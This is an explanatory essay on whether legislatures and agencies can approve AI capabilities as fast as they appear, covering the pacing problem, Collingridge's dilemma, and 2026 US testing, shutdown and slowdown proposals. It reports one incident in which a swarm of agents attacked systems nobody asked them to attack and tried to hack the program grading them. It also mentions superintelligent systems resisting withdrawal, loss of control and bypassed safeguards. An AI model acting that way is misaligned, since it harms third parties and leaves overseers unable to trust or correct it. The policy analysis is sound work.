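# Whether democratic approval of AI capabilities can keep pace with their growth

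## The worry that public approval will fall behind AI

In a democracy, a new power over people's lives normally needs public authorisation, such as a statute, a licence from an agency that the legislature set up, or a court ruling. Artificial intelligence strains this arrangement because developers keep producing systems with new capabilities. A capability is something a system can do, as distinct from the product that offers it. Legislatures, agencies and courts decide each question slowly, through hearings, votes and appeals. If every important capability needs a public decision, and capabilities arrive faster than decisions, public approval, rather than technical progress, will limit what AI may do.

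"Legitimation bottleneck" is a descriptive label for that situation, not an established term in law or political science. The nearest established term in those fields is the "pacing problem". Legitimation is the process by which the people subject to a power come to rightfully authorise it and accept it.

Most experts in the European survey *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) expected AI to outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it within a decade, and thought this very undesirable. One respondent attributed the delay to democracy itself, which is slow because it must make sure that every group in society has a say. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. Both the experts and Amodei are forecasting,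 and Amodei's company sells the technology.

### One capability from appearance to decision

Suppose an AI assistant can negotiate and sign a contract that binds its owner, in a country with no law on whether a machine may do this unsupervised.

The capability comes to light when engineers or customers notice that the newest model has it, even if nobody planned it. Somebody then has to measure how often the assistant signs terms that its owner would have refused, and test whether a hostile counterparty can trick it. In the United States, a centre in the Commerce Department, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is responsible for some testing of this general kind. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that the centre has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

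Public understanding comes more slowly than test results, since most people will form a view only once they or someone they know has dealt with a contract that a machine signed. In the debate that follows, tenants' groups want a right to cancel, small firms want the savings, and banks want to know who pays when the assistant makes a mistake. Eventually the legislature decides, perhaps allowing machine signatures below a certain sum. The decision takes effect only after an agency writes the detailed rules and firms change their software. The approval cycle is the time from when the capability first needs a public decision to when that decision takes effect.

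Some of the delay is deliberate. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, gives two reasons why regulators hold back. Early rules may stifle a technology whose initial flaws would have gone away anyway, and many inventions fail, which wastes the effort of regulating them. Regulators therefore wait for evidence, and good evidence tends to come from wide use.

If the approval cycle takes three years and a capability this important arrives every six months, six will be under review at any time. That is tolerable if the institutions can handle six at once. If they can finish only one a year while two arrive, the backlog will grow by one every year without limit. More reviewers would clear the backlog, but they would not by themselves make each decision more current. When the decision on the contract assistant takes effect, the model that the testers examined will be nearly three years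 old.

### Waiting for approval, or going ahead without it

Under approval in advance, nobody may build, release or use something until a public body has allowed it. The contract assistant goes unused for the whole cycle. Small firms keep paying lawyers for routine agreements, and people who cannot afford a lawyer go without contracts. The loss draws little protest because nobody sees the contracts that were never made.

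Part of this delay is avoidable. In the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland argues that if lawyers and officials start studying a technology only shortly before it is introduced, it is held up while they learn about it. If they started earlier, he argues, the wait would be shorter and the technology's design might be better.

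The opposite failure is that people use the assistant anyway. Landlords adopt it, dismiss the staff who used to draft leases, and build their accounts around it. By the time the legislature votes, a refusal would disrupt things many people rely on, so the vote becomes a formality. Some companies plan for this. Margan describes firms that enter a market where the law is unclear or unfavorable, grow quickly, and turn their users into a lobby. This strategy is called "too big to ban" or "Travis's law", after the former Uber chief Travis Kalanick. Governments can also set deadlines that leave little time for debate. *The 30-Day problem* (Enow, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 the Pentagon required deployment of the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, although existing law still applied to them.

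An episode from June 2026 gives some idea of how disruptive a late refusal can be. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign users, including foreign nationals inside the United States. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the company could not easily separate these users from others and disabled the models for every customer worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's notice to clients, warned that companies might have to control access wherever they had built such a model into internal tools or autonomous agents. The order was an export control imposed on security grounds, not a public verdict on a capability,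 and it took effect within days, so it is a poor example of slow control.

An AI system that is used before the public approves it can still be controlled afterwards through courts, liability, inspection or elections. A court might void a lease that the assistant signed, or make the developer pay for the tenant's loss. This accountability afterwards works tolerably for harms that money can repair, but badly where the harm is irreversible or where so many people depend on the system that no judge or minister will switch it off.

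### Collingridge's dilemma and Marchant's pacing problem

Both failures were familiar long before AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, wrote that society can control a technology while it is young, but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

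*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) identifies three assumptions behind the argument. The first is that a technology has an early phase and a late one. The second is that knowledge about the technology is scarce early and plentiful late, and the third is that the power to control it is greatest early and declines later. Power declines through what Collingridge called entrenchment, as other technologies come to depend on the new one and its course becomes hard to change. The contract assistant would reach that point when payment systems, insurance policies and other firms' assistants all relied on machine signatures. Liebert and Schmidt also see a weakness in the argument because Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". The dilemma therefore gives no date by which a legislature must act.

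Collingridge still thought some control was possible. He looked for ways to keep decisions correctable, such as holding several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment before a technology became too hard to change. Following his reasoning, Genus and Stirling argue that a society can change course more easily with many small units than with a few large ones that depend on specialised and capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its handful of developers and enormous data centres, looks much more like the second arrangement. Liebert and Schmidt object that a society that took Collingridge's criteria seriously might develop no new technologies at all.

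Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technology is accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. He pointed to gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and very slow courts, which leave some problems under obsolete frameworks and others without meaningful governance. This tendency of a technology to change faster than the law that governs it is called the pacing problem.

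One of Marchant's examples suggests that slowness is only part of the problem. The US Congress tied the deadlines and duties in its clean-air law to a particular ozone standard, although the same law told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the old requirements unaltered would have been absurd. A quicker vote would not have helped, because the flaw was in how Congress wrote the law.

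Writers on AI often cite Collingridge and Marchant together, but Collingridge's problem is ignorance of a technology's effects, while Marchant's is delay in regulating it. A parliament that could legislate in an afternoon would avoid Marchant's pacing problem but still not know what happens when millions of AI assistants bargain with one another. Slowing the technology would help with that only to the extent that testers can learn about the harms from trials and small-scale use, and some harms may appear only at full scale.

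### Late rules and late permission

The effect of a delay depends on what the law says in the meantime. If the law allows whatever it does not forbid, a slow legislature leaves the technology unrestricted and the public unprotected. This happened in the European Union while it was writing its AI Act. The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, did not define general-purpose AI, as Tekla Emborg recalls in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). It dealt with systems built for specific purposes. ChatGPT came out after the proposal, and negotiators were still fighting over the gap in December 2023.

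Old laws can also hide a lag by appearing to cover new technologies. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) use "regulatory debt" for what builds up when a government regulates new technologies through statutes written for other industries and purposes. They borrow the idea from programming, where each new feature built on hasty code takes more work than the last.

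If the law forbids something until an official approves it, the same delay has the opposite effect. Approval comes late, so the public is protected from the new thing but also goes without it. Medicines are the standard example. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to add many more candidates. He therefore wants stricter control of AI models, where he thinks the rules are late, and faster approval of drugs that AI helps to discover.

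The two demands are consistent because they address different lags, but they also suit his company. Yao Xu and Guo Borui, who wrote the Fudan University analysis, argue that compulsory testing would cost Anthropic little, because it already pays for such work, but would heavily burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. That is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but the distinction between the two lags is valid regardless of who makes it.

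### What needs approving, and what approval confers

A public body could require permission to train a model, to release it, or to use it in a given field. Emborg mentions an open letter of March 2023 that called for a moratorium on training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Amodei proposes controls on release. Outside testers would examine models above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in one of four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Drafts of the EU's AI Act set duties for particular uses, such as police software that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend.

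The number of decisions waiting for approval depends on whether the public votes on training a model, releasing it, or using it in a particular field. A vote on training would come before anyone knew that the model could sign contracts. A vote on release would apply equally to contracts for leases and for printer paper. Approval by field could allow the model to buy printer paper but not to sign leases, and it would rest on better knowledge. But there are far more uses than models, so a body that examined every use would have the largest backlog.

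Approval is supposed to make a power legitimate, which can mean either that people in fact accept it or that it has a right to be obeyed. Theories differ on what gives it that right. A power can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. For example, customers may happily accept a service that broke the law to reach them, and a parliament may properly authorise something that most voters dislike.

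American opinion on AI shows such a gap. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. The elected Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown. The polls measure public acceptance and don't change who has the authority to decide.

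Private firms may need legitimacy too. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a study of automated decision systems, defines power as the ability to unilaterally make decisions that affect other people's interests. By that definition, the engineers who design a system, the firm that deploys it and the person who uses it all hold power over the people it affects, and each must be able to justify that power. So even a flawless public decision to release the contract assistant would not settle whether a particular landlord may use it on a tenant who has nowhere else to go.

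Measures that save time can be less legitimate. Marchant came to favour "soft law", meaning codes, standards and guidelines that no court directly enforces. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), he reports that about two-thirds of 634 such programmes for AI had no public mechanism for ensuring that the programme fulfilled its commitments. Those that worked better had credible indirect enforcement, and people saw them as legitimate.

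There are three main answers to the worry:

- Build public bodies that can decide quickly, as Kornbluh urges, perhaps along the lines of Enow's standing expert bodies, which would act within limits set by elected representatives.
- Slow the technology, as Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes in calling for a halt on the way to uncontrollable general AI and superintelligence while people build other kinds of AI and the institutions to manage them.
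- Do without approval in advance and rely on accountability afterwards, a position close to the light-touch regulation that Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, recommends so that the law can meet core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

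## The case for approval bodies built to act quickly

A legislature can authorise AI releases without voting on every model. It votes once on which dangers are unacceptable, which body will look for them and what that body may do when it finds one. The body then handles each release, within limits that the legislature can change or withdraw. This arrangement is called delegation. In the United States, Congress does not vote on each new aircraft design because it has delegated their approval to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

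Suppose a legislature takes three years to pass a statute, and the standing body it creates takes two months to review a model. The country waits three years only once, and each later model takes two months. Legislators still debate how much danger is worth how much benefit, and voters can hold them responsible for the result. The standing body only has to decide whether a given model exceeds the limit set in the statute.

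### Amodei's move from disclosure to a blocking power

Amodei came to this position late. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could foresee that AI might help people make biological weapons or might escape human control, but not what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written then risked imposing pointless paperwork and missing the real hazards. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, he says, those that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Amending a statute is much harder than rewriting a company policy.

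Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The aim was to gather evidence that would allow precise legislation later. Amodei says this evidence now exists, above all from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary of its proposals that Anthropic published with Amodei's essay, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

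He now wants regulation modelled on the FAA. Outside testing and the government's power to block or reverse a release would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Rules would also guard against political favouritism. He adds that stricter measures may become necessary if AI becomes more like nuclear material than aircraft.

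The rules proposed in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and which either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would exempt most of the start-ups and universities that Yao and Guo worried about. A covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and a "system card" describing its tests whenever it released a significantly more capable model. It would also engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of its latest risk report.

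A government agency would then look for four kinds of violation:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

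This is looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would not have to wait for the agency's approval, and the outside review would follow each six-monthly risk report rather than each model release. This would avoid a backlog of models awaiting approval, which is an advantage when models arrive quickly. But a dangerous model could reach the public before any outsider had reported on it. Anthropic also offers legislators optional restraints on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for every remedy or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

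When the essay appeared, Axios judged in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that the essay's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Three months later, Senate negotiators were discussing a government power to block releases, according to a Reuters report cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

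OpenAI published a different design, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), eight days before Anthropic published its own. It would give the central role to the Commerce Department's testing centre, which most documents still call by its earlier name, CAISI. Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

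CAISI would test the model and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block anything. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and make its own decision. Congress would also set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI argues for the deadline on the grounds that developers learn from releasing improved versions step by step, and that an evaluator with unlimited time could prevent this. It also wants several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper. In the same document, OpenAI says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation, but it leaves every release decision to the lab that built the model.

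Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a policy institute, reviewed the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which borrows OpenAI's title. Khan grants that the design keeps a government censor from standing between a company and its users. She also thinks disclosure beforehand and liability afterwards would work for most harms, but not for catastrophes. In her view, the deadline rule makes matters worse because the regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest".

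### Twenty models and twelve evaluations

If developers submit 20 models in a year and the evaluators can finish 12, the other eight are subject to the deadline default, which is the outcome the law prescribes when a reviewer runs late.

If a missed deadline allows release, as OpenAI proposes, eight models (40% of the year's total) go out unexamined. No backlog builds up, because the late cases leave the queue, but the same thing happens the next year. The evaluators don't choose which eight go unexamined unless the law lets them take the riskiest models first. A developer that expected a bad result would have reason to submit in a crowded month, and every developer would have some reason to oppose a bigger budget for the evaluator.

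If a missed deadline extends the wait, the eight untested models carry over to the next year. Another 20 then arrive, the evaluators finish 12, and 16 remain. After three years 24 models are waiting, which is two years' work. A model that joined the queue then would probably be obsolete before anyone could use it. An extension works much better when the shortage is temporary, for example when evaluators who can handle 20 models a year receive ten of them in one month. Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. That would deal with such surges, but if the extension ran out with the model still untested, the law would again need a rule on whether it could be released.

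If a missed deadline bars release, the eight models stay off the market and their developers have to apply again. No untested model reaches the public, but a staff shortage deprives people of eight models that may have been harmless and useful. Developers would then lobby to fund the evaluator, while opponents of AI could stop new models by cutting its budget.

Changing the default for late reviews doesn't add reviewers. To examine all 20 models, the evaluators would need two-thirds more capacity or a way to do fewer full reviews. OpenAI proposes limiting evaluation to the most capable systems and setting thresholds for when a new version needs retesting. If eight of the 20 submissions were updates too minor to need a full review, 12 full reviews would be enough. A legislature could also set the default according to the danger, allowing release of a small update if its review is late but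 blocking a model whose developer reports that it could help build a weapon.

Kornbluh wants to use defaults to discipline the agency itself. She proposes that the statute give it specific duties and firm deadlines, with rules that take effect automatically if it is late. Her precedent is a 1984 law in which Congress, frustrated with the slow progress of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), banned the land disposal of untreated hazardous waste in stages. The EPA could keep disposal of a given waste legal by setting a standard for treating it beforehand. Under provisions that environmental lawyers called "hammers", the ban on a waste became total if the EPA had set no standard for it by the final deadline, in May 1990, and some wastes faced milder restrictions if the EPA missed an earlier deadline.

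The hammers worked by making delay harmful to industry, which usually gains when a regulator is late. Companies faced losing their landfills, so they needed the standards on time. The agency issued the last large group of standards as the final deadline arrived.

The precedent suits writing AI safety standards better than reviewing individual models. The agency was setting rules for classes of waste whose chemistry would not change while it worked, whereas an AI evaluator faces a stream of new systems. The technique carries over easily to standards. Congress could require every frontier model to meet the strictest safeguards until the responsible agency publishes more precise standards.

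### The American proposals of late 2026

Three plans that appeared in November 2026 differ mainly in who does the checking and when it starts.

House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a SAFE AI Act. Kornbluh reports that the government would assign the testers, so developers could not pick lenient ones, and that testing would come before public release or broad use inside the company. Internal use matters because a lab can use a powerful model for its own research long before customers see it. Developers would be liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules.

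Senator Mark Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), starts with a common hazard scale. Technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Energy Department classifies nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels. The agencies would have six months to publish the scale. Kelly sets no consequence for missing that deadline, so one of Kornbluh's automatic rules would clearly fit here. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to facilities and models, and review safeguards while the models were being built.

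In California, experts reporting to Governor Gavin Newsom reached a similar view. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes state baseline standards, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. According to Kornbluh, state-licensed auditors would monitor the largest labs continuously.

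Placing examiners inside the lab may speed up approval more than any deadline would. If testing begins only when a developer submits a finished model, every week of testing adds a week to the approval cycle. An examiner who has followed the model through training can do much of the work before the developer is ready to release it. Askland's argument for starting early applies to testers too.

Emergency powers also depend on somebody recognising the emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that a law can authorise a shutdown without settling what evidence triggers it or whether anyone has tested the procedure. In October, Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill with a numerical trigger. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the bill applies when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake,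 and in effect makes the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Critics in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) object that a technology company should not decide the acceptable number of deaths. California's transparency law already uses the same two figures to describe a foreseeable danger, so the harm need not have happened yet. Still, any such threshold will exclude some serious harms.

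None of these plans was law in early December 2026, and no federal statute required a risk evaluation before release. The main measures stood as follows:

- The executive order of June 2026 is voluntary. It invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, as two members of Congress explain in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating such models but did not publish it, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report.
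- The White House accord of September 2026 is "morally binding", in the phrase that Kornbluh quotes. She counts it among the industry's promises to police itself.
- The Great American AI Act began in June as a discussion draft from two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would write CAISI into law under a director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).
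- The Senate bill that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating had no public text when Stan described it in mid-September. It would let the government block certain unsafe models, let companies challenge the decision in federal court, and override state AI laws.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would compel developers to take part in Energy Department testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refused. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action after its referral to committee.
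- A House bill from Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. It dates from July, when Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covered it.
- The SAFE AI Act is an outline whose sponsors are still seeking advice on the text, and Kelly's plan is a framework, not a bill.
- In California, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On 8 December, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported a bill to station independent auditors inside the companies.

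Unpassed federal bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers and are preparing legislation that would require independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Congress has therefore not yet made the slow decision on which this approach depends.

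### Private regulators under a public licence

Most of these systems would not stop an assistant that signs leases, since it poses no risk of causing a pandemic or disabling a power grid. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. A government body that tried to judge every such use would need far more staff than one that tests a few frontier models.

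*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) offers a way to spread this work. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They see two shortcomings in current regulation. The first is a technical deficit, in which legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. Governments respond by leaving the details to industry standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark call the result a democratic deficit, because private organisations then make choices about values that should belong to accountable public ones.

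Under their proposal, the government sets the required outcome and private firms work out how to achieve it. For the lease-signing assistant, a legislature might require that no more than one machine-signed lease in 10,000 contain an unlawful term. Private regulators would apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve this. Any company selling such an assistant would have to hire a licensed regulator, which might use its own AI to sample leases every night. The government would audit the regulators against the required outcome and could withdraw a licence. When the assistants changed, the regulators could change their tests the same week without a new vote.

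Companies would look for the least demanding regulator. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing and audits to keep the required result fixed, so that regulators compete on cost and technique. This is persuasive where results are easy to count, as with unlawful lease terms or fraudulent bank transactions. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because a lax regulator and a strict one may both have perfect records until the first disaster. Hadfield and Clark do not expect the model to work everywhere.

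Amodei accepts licensed private evaluators as an alternative to a government agency for frontier models. To stop "evaluator shopping", Anthropic suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. But random assignment would also remove much of the competition for customers that is supposed to drive innovation in a regulatory market. Khan doubts that frontier testing needs private assessors. Governments use them when there are too many assessments to handle directly, but there are only about five frontier developers. She argues that public testers might be quicker to set up and harder for the industry to influence.

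### Capture, scarce staff and the courts

A body that moves fast is especially vulnerable to industry capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. It revises its standards often, and each revision gives the best-informed companies another chance to shape them. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Khan replies that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, so even a neutral statute would in effect put industry in charge if it relied on industry benchmarks. Staffing adds to the problem because few people outside the labs know how to test these models, and many of CAISI's hires may later return to the labs.

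Supporters propose several safeguards against industry capture. Khan recommends that the evaluator publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. Staff could face conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before joining a developer. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, so that none depends on the company it examines. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined consumer and AI-safety organisations in a September letter asking the Senate to let government, not companies, set binding standards. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also calls for compulsory government testing at the frontier, but wants industry expertise involved from the start. These safeguards reduce the risk of capture but slow decisions somewhat. American agencies must normally give notice of a new binding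 rule, take comments and justify the result, which exposes industry influence but takes time.

Funding is a more obvious obstacle. Kornbluh puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million a year, against the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Divided among 20 models, CAISI's entire budget would provide $500,000 for each. By Khan's reading, the House draft implies roughly $100 million a year, or $5 million a model. She thinks computing power would not be the main constraint, because testing a model costs far less than training one. It would be harder to hire experts, since AI companies can outbid the government for them, and to obtain secure facilities for classified work. The faster hiring rules OpenAI proposes would not close the pay gap. The small number of frontier developers also helps, since a few dozen good testers could cover a large share of the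 frontier.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, two of the dangers that matter most in these plans, and more money would not immediately produce one. Definitions can also take years. Khan observes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. She worries that if Congress overrides state AI laws before the federal evaluator can function, neither level of government will be in control. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks, for a similar reason, that it would do more harm than good as written. Anthropic says Congress should leave state laws alone unless it enacts something at least as strong. Congress could go further and keep state laws in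 force until the federal evaluator has begun work.

The courts have meanwhile weakened American agencies. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will and has told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of its own statute. A president could therefore fire the leaders of a new AI agency after an unwelcome decision, or a judge who read the law differently could rule against the agency.

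The danger of political direction is real. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the June 2026 order against Anthropic came days after the company released Fable 5, once officials had learned that users could bypass the model's safeguards. The government can evidently act quickly when it wants to. But the digital-rights group EFF argues that the administration has repeatedly singled out Anthropic. After the company resisted demands to use its models for autonomous killing and domestic spying, the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", and a court temporarily blocked the resulting sanctions. Anthropic's framework would require an agency to treat equally capable models alike and would give developers a fast appeal to a judge.

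Kornbluh proposes writing precise duties into the statute, which would leave less for a judge to reinterpret or a president to ignore. She would also give the agency its own source of funds and let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules, so that enforcement would not depend on one official staying in office.

This remedy conflicts with Amodei's worry that detailed rules become outdated. If Congress wrote the tests into law, it would protect them from hostile judges and presidents, but it might then need years to replace a test that no longer measured anything important. It could instead write only the duties, deadlines and defaults into the statute, and expressly give the agency discretion over the tests. *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended deference, still requires judges to respect discretion that Congress has validly granted. The agency could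 then change the tests as quickly as the models change, although the president could dismiss the agency head who controls them.

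## The case for slowing AI until the public has decided

Slowing AI, like speeding up agencies, could help public approval catch up with the technology. Supporters of a slowdown want developers to hold back the most powerful systems until society has had time to decide about them, and some would allow such systems to be built only if the public agrees.

### A ban that needs public support to end

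The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

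Either condition can be met without the other. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligent system was safe, the public might refuse it because it would leave most people without paid work. The preamble lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity alongside extinction, and computer scientists have no special authority to decide how much of each risk a society should accept. When the Future of Life Institute announced the statement, it complained that companies were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

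The case for asking first depends on whether people could change their minds later. They can stop buying a new phone, and a regulator can withdraw a bad drug. A superintelligent system might resist withdrawal, or armies, banks and ministries might rely on it so heavily that no government would dare switch it off. That would be an extreme form of Collingridge's entrenchment, and voters could no longer reject the system. If the public is not ready to decide before that point, only delay preserves its choice, because a society that waits too long can still go ahead.

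But delay also does some people irreversible harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower progress but recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The signatories limit this harm by asking for a ban on superintelligence alone, which would let developers keep improving the contract assistant or narrow systems that search for drugs.

The signatories do not say who would judge whether public support was strong enough, or whether a poll would do instead of a vote in parliament. Their term "buy-in" also suggests accepting a decision more than authorising it.

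### An option to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing the frontier means controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of capability. The signatories believe that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance faster than people can understand it. They also write that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

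The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the employees asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. This helped the letter win the support of both OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei, and the official support of their companies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, thought the wording too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

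One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, said he signed the letter because he wants democratic processes, not individual labs, to set the pace of AI progress. He argues that this is impossible while the public and lawmakers lack information about what the labs are training and how they use it internally. The letter would not delay AI development by itself, because the US government, presumably together with others, would still have to decide when to use the new tools and when to stop.

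### Amodei's speed limit

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, for two reasons. He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its next generation. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

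His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which appeared at the end of November, turned this into five principles for legislation:

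- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out compulsory tests.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly an employee's access would check that safety practices were adequate and that the company followed them.
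- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much stronger model could not immediately help to build its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The speed limit is the most specific of these. Labs have long used AI for routine research tasks, such as writing code that filters data, and Amodei does not want to ban that. But he thinks no company should attempt full recursive self-improvement. To separate the two, he proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

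During this wait, a company could still sell products built on the new model, such as a better contract assistant, from the first day, as long as its own researchers did not use the model to develop the next one. The public would therefore gain time to decide about later models, but not about the one already on sale.

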